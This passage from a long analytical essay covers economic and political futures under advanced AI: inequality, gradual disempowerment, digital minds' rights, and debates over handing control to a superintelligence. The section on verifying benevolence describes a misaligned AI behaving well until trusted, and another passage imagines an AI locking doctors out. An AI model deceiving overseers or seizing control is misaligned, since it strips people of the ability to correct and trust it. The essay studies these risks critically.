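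All of this assumes that people own something. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults have 8.5% of income but only 2% of wealth, while the richest tenth have 52% of income and 76% of wealth. If people's total income rose tenfold and were divided in proportion to present wealth, the poorest half would have about 2.4 times their present income and the richest tenth about 15 times. Many people in the poorest half own nothing or owe more than they own, and they would receive no income.

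Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that full automation would make the world so much richer that even a small holding would pay for a comfortable retirement. Mechanize's business is automating work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it admits that people with negligible capital could starve. The return on a holding also matters, not just its size. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, pointed out that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, while an ordinary American retirement saver couldn't. If the best returns go to people who can invest in private companies, everyone else's share of total wealth will shrink faster.

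Trammell and Patel conclude that, if machines do all the work and the rich don't become unusually generous, a steeply progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that this conclusion combines many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out, how much investment returns differ and who ultimately pays a tax on capital. Still, if wages are close to zero, a government that wants to help people without property has to get the money from people or machines that have it.

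Property must also stay secure. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that it would, in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, because uploads would live through many generations during a single human one. Hanson's typical upload runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, so 25 years pass for it in about nine days. If each generation of uploads had only a 0.1% chance of seizing human property, the chance that 1,000 generations in a row would leave it alone is

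0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

Humans would then have a 63% chance of losing everything within 25 years.

Hanson compares biological humans to retirees, whom people rarely kill or rob. He again hopes that shared institutions would protect the humans, since violence is more common between separated groups. But retirees can vote, and most workers expect to retire, while no upload would expect to become a biological human.

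### Would anyone still pay for human work?

Customers might want some jobs done by a person. In a passage reprinted in Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggests that people might still prefer human athletes, artists and lovers, much as buyers now pay extra for handmade goods.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. In 2026 he described an economy that people still lead, and in which they move into new roles as machines take over their old ones. In an earlier essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he proposed that people decide what they want and have AI agents bargain for it on their behalf. Someone kept awake by a building site, for example, could have her agent negotiate compensation with the builder's agent in seconds.

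Human owners could pay for a lot of human work. In the 1,000-fold example, they receive ten times today's total output. If they spent a tenth of that on services from other people, total wages would equal all of today's output, compared with 60% of it now. People without property could then earn about two-thirds more than workers do today.

Restrepo thinks enough computing power would make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse superhuman medical care for a sick child because it lacked that touch. They surely wouldn't. But people still watch sprinters even though cars are faster, and a machine can't supply a race between humans. Krier's picture depends on how much of their money people would spend on things only humans can provide.

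The leading roles may be harder to keep than the athletes' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to those that let AI decide. A manager who mostly approves her AI's recommendations slows the company down, which gives her employer a reason to cut her job.

### Property or a guaranteed income

In Tegmark's libertarian utopia people live off their property, and in his egalitarian utopia they live off a guaranteed income. Property owners don't need anyone to approve their income each year. But property only helps people who already own some when wages collapse, and anyone who loses it afterwards can't earn it back by working. A guaranteed income reaches everyone, including children born later, but whoever pays it can cut it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about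 half of it, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete for funding in each year's budget like other spending.

The terms of the deal matter in both utopias. Suppose an AI buys a family's farm for $50,000 a year forever. If AIs later bid up the price of land a hundredfold, the family may not be able to rent a field with the money. A right to a fixed share of the economy's output would keep pace with growth. A government could also combine the two systems by giving every citizen shares in a fund that owned part of the machine economy and banning their sale. Citizens would still rely on the government to run the fund honestly.

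### How people could lose power without a takeover

Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need protects people more than votes or consumer choices do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. They call its loss "gradual disempowerment", in which institutions stop needing people and people lose the ability to steer them, without any AI seizing power. It might happen like this:

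1. Companies replace workers with AI, because AI is cheaper and they can copy it. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear.
2. As wages fall, people buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. Companies increasingly serve whoever has money, including other companies that AIs run.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI, so they can fill the treasury without a healthy and educated population.
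4. AI takes over the army, the police and the civil service, so no soldier or clerk is left to refuse an order.
5. Elections go on, but politicians ask AI what to enact and what existing laws mean, and voters can no longer back their demands with a strike or an uprising.

The steps reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for governments to slow them down. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

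People might remain rich even as they lose power, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The scenario in which income rises 17-fold would be an example. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy, though virtual entertainment might be almost free.

A guaranteed income would prevent poverty but wouldn't restore people's power. Governments that depend on taxpayers have to keep them productive and fairly cooperative. If citizens instead depend on government payments, the government has power over them. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on the tokens, or chunks of text, that AI models process, and says legislators should pass it before governments lose their reason to care what happens to citizens.

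The usual evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Its example supports setting up strong institutions before the money arrives, but doesn't show that they would survive full automation, because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and clerks.

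Humans might also choose to hand ownership to AIs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes special companies for AI agents, points out that an owner whose AI is doing well might rationally pay it a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. The paper responds to worries about disempowerment by saying that humans will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that those rights would mean much once the government could ignore voters without consequences.

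### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that such accounts treat people as onlookers, because they include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse and leave out the feedback that might stop it. People who lose their jobs or their independence get angry and organize. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

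He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies, so a single worldwide slide seems unlikely to him. People whose living depends on AI might come into open conflict with people who have lost theirs because of it. Fear of superintelligence could change politics enough to redirect AI development before anyone builds a superintelligence.

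These are good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but weaker reasons to think that people would win. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they won limits on the use of AI after a strike of almost five months, but this worked because the studios still needed them. Resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments depend on the people resisting. National differences may not last either, if countries that hold AI back fall behind those that don't.

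Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe. They therefore disagree mostly about how likely people are to react in time, and neither gives a way to measure that.

### What would digital people be owed?

If the workers in Hanson's economy are conscious, human owners are living off very poorly paid people. Hanson pictures uploads working perhaps 12 hours a day, and most of them are copies made for a short task and then deleted. They suffer no hunger or disease, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. He thinks most would be glad to exist and would see the end of a short-lived copy as much like forgetting an evening. But investors would have chosen to copy people who accept low pay and short lives, so their contentment is little evidence that the arrangement is fair. Hanson has also suggested taxing uploads and their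 copies to compensate the humans who lose out, and he admits that this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

Digital people might even have stronger claims to resources than humans do. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". At $0.10 an hour, a digital person could run all year for $876. A faster one might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

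Engineers might also build minds that could feel more pleasure than any human. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. A designed mind needn't have that imbalance. Under simple utilitarianism, where the only goal is the greatest total wellbeing, we would then have to give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

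Most people reject that conclusion, but ordinary ideas of fairness also cause problems. Suppose a country spends $200 billion a year on a basic income of $20,000 for each of its 10 million residents. If 90 million digital people move in and receive equal payments, everyone gets $2,000, which is enough for a digital person to live well but too little for a human. If the country instead spends the money to support as many years of life as possible, it would favor digital people, because $20,000 supports a human for one year or a digital person for almost 23.

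The country could favour humans or limit how many digital people anyone may create. Shulman and Bostrom warn that favouring humans over minds with the same experiences and abilities may resemble racial supremacy. They find limits on copying easier to defend, because people would probably accept similar limits on themselves. For example, if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would soon regulate the machines and might require parents to put up enough money to support each child.

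### Should every copy get a vote?

An uploaded candidate in a city of a million voters could make a million copies of herself for election day. At $0.10 an hour, running them for 24 hours would cost $2.4 million. Hanson says briefly that giving each upload one vote "works badly". He thinks weighting votes by how fast each upload runs is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies might have to share her voting power with them.

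| Rule | Votes for the candidate and her million copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 1,000,001 | Whoever can afford the most copies wins |
| Copies share one vote | 1 | A copy with its own life and opinions has almost no say, even decades later |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 1,000,001 if all run at human speed | Whoever can afford the most computing power wins |
| Votes for biological humans only | 0 | Minds that may matter just as much have no say |

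Making a digital person's copies share one vote works best against people who copy themselves just before an election to gain votes, but it would be unjust to a copy that had been a separate person for fifty years. A waiting period before new copies received full votes would be fairer to such copies, but it would only delay the point at which digital people outnumbered human voters and could rewrite the rules on property and taxes.

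Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing would find this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. That depends on how much the economy grows. If it grew to 1,000 times today's size, 0.01% would leave humans with a tenth of what they have now. It would have to grow 10,000-fold for them to break even, so they would be wise to ask for a guaranteed minimum as well as a share.

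The compromise also has to last after humans become a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it, but they ask whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences so that she will consent. Many people would object to engineering human children that way, and humans would have good reason to object if an AI did it to them.

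### An economy with nobody in it

Digital workers have no claims if they feel nothing. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes the "mindless outsourcers" scenario. An uploaded person finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic program than do her own sums, and later hires another program to put her thoughts into words. Competitors who hand over more of their thinking earn more and make more copies of themselves. Eventually the most successful businesses may be bundles of specialized programs with nothing like a human mind among them, and perhaps no consciousness at all. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the result to a Disneyland without children.

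Nobody knows whether competition would remove consciousness. Perhaps every system that plans and learns as flexibly as a person is conscious, in which case the bundles would be too. Human owners could also live well off such an economy for as long as they kept their share. But if people accepted the 99.99% compromise and the minds on the other side turned out to feel nothing, they would have given away almost everything without benefiting anyone.

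## Should people hand control to a benevolent superintelligence?

People might also choose to let an AI run the world if it governed better than any human could and seemed to wish everyone well. Writers on AI call this deliberate transfer of final control over society a "handover", and they call support for it "handoverism". Scott Alexander defended handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta's AI division had all publicly rejected the idea.

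Many people who expect a handover don't sound enthusiastic about it. Teslo describes a developer at a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome. He couldn't see where else humanity would go once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying, which he feared most.

### What separates a handover from delegation?

A hospital that lets an AI choose drug doses has only delegated a task, as long as its doctors can overrule the AI and could manage without it. If the AI locked the doctors out, it would have seized control. In a handover, the doctors themselves would give the AI the final say, with no right to take it back. Gradual disempowerment would leave the doctors with about as little control, without anyone having decided to give it up.

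The amount of work AI does is therefore a poor guide to whether people are still in control. A country could staff every ministry with humans and still lose control by giving an AI a veto that nobody could remove. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that people already leave some decisions to AI whenever they use a programming agent.

It also matters who makes the decision. If a company's directors told their AI to take charge of the world, they would be giving up control by choice, but everyone else would have it taken from them. The company itself might lose control even earlier. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has warned about the risks of handing work to AI inside the leading companies. Apollo wants the government to receive reports on how much of the relevant work AI already does.

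### Alexander's five forms of handover

Alexander distinguishes five forms, which he names Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four names come from human politics. If each form works like its namesake, power would divide roughly like this:

| Form | Human model | What the AI would presumably decide | What people would presumably keep |
|---|---|---|---|
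| Kemalist AI | An army that guards the constitution | When a government has broken the basic rules, and what happens then | Ordinary politics within those rules |
| President Claude | An elected head of government | Everyday policy | Courts, elections and perhaps the power to dismiss it |
| Parliament of Angels | A legislature | Laws, after many AIs have bargained over them | Some influence through the AIs that represent them |
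| Night Watchman | A state that only prevents violence, theft and fraud | How to keep the peace | Everything else |
| God | None | Everything, including its own future | Whatever it leaves to them |

In the last form, which needs the least interpretation, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Alexander asks why they shouldn't simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks he favours this version, but she isn't sure she has understood him.

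The Kemalist form is modeled on Turkey's army, which long regarded itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and returned power to civilians within about three years each time. This form sounds much milder because an AI guardian might not need to act for a century. The guardian would still be in charge in quiet years by the standard of the legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who argued in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides when an emergency suspends the normal rules. Turkey's coups also produced new constitutions that gave the officers a lasting say in politics. Civilian governments eventually brought the army under control, but people could hardly do that to a superintelligence.

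President Claude might not involve a handover. If voters can dismiss the AI and the state can run without it, the voters have only hired it. But if AI drafted every law for twenty years and nobody else learned how, the state might no longer be able to run without it.

A parliament of AIs would offer some protection against one member with bad values, provided the others didn't share the flaw, as copies of a single model probably would. The Night Watchman resembles Tegmark's gatekeeper, and people might barely notice it. Like the guardian, though, it would need enough power to stop anyone who resisted, so its restraint would depend on its values.

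### How would a handover come about?

Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the most concrete account of handover. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen instead.

In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so countries can see what the others are doing and enforce safety rules, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The world also deliberately enters "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which the targets are the computers that AI needs.

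The ten years matter because they affect who could hand over control. The AI Futures Project argues that if the race continues and some company manages to align its AI, a tiny group of people, or possibly one person, will command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would give that group options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Any handover in those months would be that group's choice. After a decade of open research, with many companies at a similar level, governments and the public could at least see the decision coming.

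Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario the least bad plan they know of. They recommend the deal and predict what would follow from it, but they don't predict that governments will make it. They also expect companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, so the later date depends almost entirely on two rival governments trusting each other, or being able to check on each other, well enough to wait.

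### Should the best ruler rule?

The main argument for a handover is that government is a service. People want a government to keep them safe, settle their disputes and spend their taxes well, and nobody has a right to do those jobs badly. If a superintelligence could do them far better, people should let it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters compare this with self-driving cars. They argue that humans should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand it control would likewise be irrational or even unethical.

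A city can test self-driving cars by counting crashes over millions of trips, and can return to human drivers if the cars disappoint, but nobody can run a thousand superintelligent governments and count the failures. Failure would also be harder to define, because people agree on what a crash is but disagree about inheritance, abortion and how much a country owes to foreigners. A more intelligent ruler could settle those disputes only if they have correct answers that intelligence can find.

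Much of government isn't like that. Nearly everyone wants fewer floods, frauds and epidemics, and a superintelligence could probably help with all of them. But people could get that help by delegating the work and keeping a veto. The service argument therefore supports a handover only if keeping the veto would do enough harm to justify giving it up. It might, since voters could overrule the AI when it was right for reasons they couldn't follow.

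Competition is a stronger reason to hand over control. Countries and companies that make AI wait for human approval may fall behind rivals that don't. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who writes that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that for decades nothing has predicted success better than working with the coming world of machines. Roon adds that organizations end up giving more and more of themselves to that world, whatever their original goal. This is only an impression, but if it is right, people will lose control anyway, and their only choice is whether to give it to an AI they have examined or let it pass to whichever AIs compete best.

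A supporter can also point out that human rule has risks every year, whereas a handover is a single gamble. Suppose that with superintelligences around and humans in charge, there is a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that a handover has a 10% chance of going badly, but ends the yearly risk if it goes well. Over 21 years of human rule, the chance of catastrophe adds up to

1 − 0.995^21 ≈ 10%

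so if nothing else changed, anyone who planned to keep humans in charge for longer than that would do better to hand over now.

But waiting could make a handover safer. Let q be the current risk that a handover goes badly, and suppose research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one more year is better if

0.995 × (1 − 0.9q) > 1 − q

which holds whenever q is above about 4.8%. Starting from 10%, people should wait seven years. Their overall chance of a good outcome then rises from 90% to about 92%. On these numbers, even a convinced supporter should be patient, as the AI Futures Project is. If research made no progress, waiting would only add danger. And if a benevolent AI's values might later change, a handover wouldn't end the yearly risk in the first place.

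### Could anyone know that it was benevolent?

Teslo doubts that people could ever be sure enough of an AI's benevolence to hand it control. An AI with other aims would have every reason to behave well until people trusted it, so the obvious test of giving it limited power and watching how it behaves could be misleading.

Suppose people start out 90% confident that an AI is benevolent, and a benevolent AI would certainly pass a ten-year trial. If an AI with other aims would pass with probability s, their confidence after a successful trial should be

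0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × s)

If only one in a hundred such AIs could keep up the pretence, their confidence rises to 99.9%. If all of them could, it stays at 90%, because ten years of perfect government provide no evidence about what the AI would do with unlimited power. A superintelligence is more likely than any other system to be able to keep up a pretence. Self-driving cars don't raise this problem, because a car doesn't drive carefully in order to be allowed to do something else later.

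Researchers may one day be able to read an AI's aims directly from its internal workings, which could get around the problem. People never verify the benevolence of human leaders either, as a supporter may point out, but they limit the damage leaders can do with elections, courts and terms of office, and every human leader eventually dies. A handover would remove those protections, which matter most when people have chosen badly.

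### Who has agreed to this?

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to one. The writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) refuses in advance, stating "I do not consent" for the record in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. "Glaude" combines "God" with "Claude", the name of Anthropic's AI.

The available polls suggest that many people would side with them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 8 in 10 Americans wanted AI kept under human control. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that people in Silicon Valley describe as utopias, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Americans do not see those futures as positive. Neither result shows what people would think of an AI that had already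 governed well for years. Someone who wants AI under human control today may be thinking of chatbots and job losses, and opinions about a technology often change once people have used it.

Support seems to be much higher among people who work on AI, but nobody has measured it properly. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours a handover, and thinks the share is higher inside the AI companies. Her estimate is informal, and she published it three weeks after moving to San Francisco. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) repeats her figure and also calls the view mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has greatly influenced AI safety.

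A referendum wouldn't solve the problem of consent, because voters couldn't reverse the decision at a later election. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom doesn't allow a person to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. People who voted for an irreversible handover would be giving up their own freedom and also that of everyone born later, who had no vote. But refusing a handover also binds later generations if it leads to a war or a dictatorship that they can't undo, so consent can't decide the matter without some estimate of the risks.

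### Is self-rule worth having if it gives worse results?

Zhou thinks perfect alignment is impossible because no complex intelligence is even aligned with itself: people, societies and AIs all have competing wishes. Zhou therefore rejects the hope that an AI could work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. In Zhou's view, any settlement leaves losers, and they would be right to reject a permanent one because their loss would be permanent too. Zhou concludes that no single force could deserve authority over everyone.

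Supporters need only claim that the AI would do better than human governments, which also produce many losers. Zhou's stronger objection is that losing under a superintelligence would be permanent, whereas people who lose an election can regroup, persuade others and win the next one. It applies most to the God form. A Night Watchman that only prevented violence could let most human disputes continue, though people who objected to the Night Watchman itself would still have lost permanently.

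Zhou also values self-rule for its own sake, and wants a future in which people can perfect themselves, not one that claims to solve all their problems for them. Many people think this way about their own lives. A mother may well know which career would suit her adult daughter, but few people would let her choose it, even if the daughter would end up happier. Most would think the career is worth having partly because the daughter chose it herself.

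This is harder to apply to politics. An electorate has a great deal of power, which protects its members against whoever rules. They would lose that protection if the electorate gave up its power, though the loss to each person seems small because one voter among millions has almost no influence. Freedom as non-domination requires this protection even when the ruler is kind. Its value depends on what people would have to give up to keep it. Many would accept somewhat higher taxes or slower medical progress, but far fewer would accept a high risk of nuclear war.

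### Do the AI companies want a handover?

Mills reported on 25 November that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some of its employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in a February interview that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems might lead research projects and give orders to humans. An old company slide that surfaced in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

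Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes giving AI the power to govern, but thinks that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

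Observers disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches Amodei's other public statements, and doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, ever had full corporate approval. Williams argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

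Most of the remarks that Mills quotes are about tasks, so they fit the distinction Amodei draws. The exception is from Amodei's 2024 essay. *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines AI systems distributing resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, which is much closer to governing. But he offered this as one possible economy, suggested that the AIs could derive their judgments from human values, and has said elsewhere that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His public record therefore doesn't show that he favours a handover. He also hasn't publicly explained how democratic processes would keep control of a system far cleverer than the people running them, and we can't infer his colleagues' views from his. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has also disavowed handoverism, according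 to Mowshowitz.

The critics have interests of their own. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wants people to have agency over the future. Both men's companies compete with Anthropic, which had first sold shares to the public a week before the dispute. Mowshowitz thinks the position that Mills attributes to "top AI executives" is largely OpenAI's.

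### Could people limit how far AI exceeds them?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry has stopped looking for an alternative to giving AI more control. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said that AI developers largely accept a future where AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. He said it rests on a shared intuition that the outcome is inevitable, not on agreement that it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, Ball presents these views as his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

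People may feel that a handover is inevitable because companies are competing. Teslo told the *New York Times*, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. If each company would gladly slow down as long as the others did too, a binding agreement could slow them all down. In that case, their feeling of helplessness is evidence that no such agreement exists, but only weak evidence that a handover is unavoidable.

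On 30 November, OpenAI proposed the beginnings of an agreement in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that AI should maximize human empowerment, which they consider a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of humanity's future to it. The first of their two principles is a limit on how far AI may exceed people, which would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability.

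Such limits need a way of measuring capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a language model gives three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the techniques for building AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so companies could use perplexity alone to compare their progress. He published OpenAI's scores even though they help its competitors.

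Perplexity may be a good way to compare two models if both are tested on the same text, but it is much less useful for comparing a model with people. Researchers found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next word better than humans do, though those models were far less capable than a person. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from later training, from tools and from running as a million copies. OpenAI would tie the first threshold to the more practical question of whether people can still monitor what the models do.

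Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is probably right if the companies judge their own safeguards, but too harsh if somebody independent can refuse permission. Medicines regulators, for example, don't limit how many drugs a company may sell, but they do stop the ones that fail.

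Mowshowitz objects more broadly that, as far as he can tell, every alternative to a handover is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. He writes that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, but the companies have no better plan and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will think of one.

One proposal Mowshowitz considers comes from Boaz Barak, who wants aligned AIs to help people monitor other AIs, stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks it is an excellent account of its kind. But it works only if something caps the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a cap. OpenAI's limits have the same weakness. A company that secretly passed the threshold would gain an advantage over those that stopped, and each company would suspect the others of doing so.

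A rule against building superintelligence would tempt companies and governments to cheat in the same way. It would be simpler to enforce, since inspectors could look for training runs above a size limit instead of judging whether safeguards were good enough. But as computers and training methods improved, building a dangerous system would take less equipment, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and searching more places.

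## What would make such a future good to live in?

Keeping control of a superintelligence wouldn't guarantee a good future, because people could still use it to build a miserable society. They might also live in great comfort after losing control. Seven conditions for a good future recur in arguments about these possibilities: material security, consent, the freedom to leave or to refuse uploading, a say in the rules, the chance to reverse mistakes, something worth doing, and decent treatment of digital people.

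Contentment isn't on the list because, if it were all that mattered, an AI could make any future count as good by altering people until they liked whatever it gave them.

### Is it enough to be content?

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the World State grows babies in bottles, sorts them into castes from Alphas down to Epsilons, and trains each caste to enjoy the work it will do. Technicians stunt the Epsilons before birth by putting alcohol into their blood. A drug called soma relieves bad moods. People stay youthful until they die at about sixty, and nearly all of them say they are happy and mean it.

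In *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten men who run the world, admits that keeping people content requires sacrifices. He suppresses great literature and most of science because they unsettle people. John, who grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare, tells him that he wants poetry, danger and freedom. Mond answers that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to typhoid and cancer, and John says he claims them all.

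Someone who thinks only feelings matter can reply that the World State's pleasures are too shallow. Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), suspects that people who look down on pleasure would change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology might offer. He may be right, but better pleasures wouldn't answer the worry about the Epsilons. An Epsilon enjoys running a lift because someone who needed a lift operator damaged his brain, so his contentment, like a Labrador's, is weak evidence that he is living well.

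### Would it matter if none of it were real?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you. You would float in a tank and believe it was all happening. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints, you would enter for life, forget having done so, and leave nobody behind who needed you. Nozick thought most people would refuse, which suggests they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

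When Dan Weijers (2014) put the 1974 version to students, 84% refused. But about a third of them gave reasons that the story rules out, such as fear that the machine would break down.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could now unplug. When he said nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality. When he told them they were really rich artists in Monaco, half did, and when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13% did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the share who chose reality, without mentioning that it comes from the prison version. De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

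The figures allow a rough estimate of how much of Nozick's result this bias explains. Let r be the share of people who would choose reality if neither life were familiar, and let s be the share whom familiarity sways. Then

r + s = 84% and r − s = 54%

so r is 69% and s is 15%. On this estimate familiarity matters, but most people would still choose reality without it. The two numbers come from different studies with different wording, though, and each of De Brigard's versions had only about 24 respondents. Weijers tried to remove the bias another way. He asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, and only 45% chose reality.

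Later philosophers dropped the choice and asked people to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one inside the machine. More than 90% of the people Richard Rowland (2017) asked favored the real one, but he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which badly weakens the result. The comparison also can't show how much pleasure reality is worth, because if the lives feel identical, anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that reality matters should pick the real one.

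Many people do seem to value reality, but the experiments don't support the near-unanimous verdict philosophers used to draw from the experience machine. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people already find fulfillment in virtual environments such as Second Life.

A virtual world for uploads needn't resemble Nozick's machine. Its residents could know it was virtual, and their friends there could be real people whom they could help or hurt. The protector god secretly arranges people's luck, so they are more deceived than the residents of that virtual world would be, even though their own bodies and surroundings are physical.

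### Security, consent and a way out

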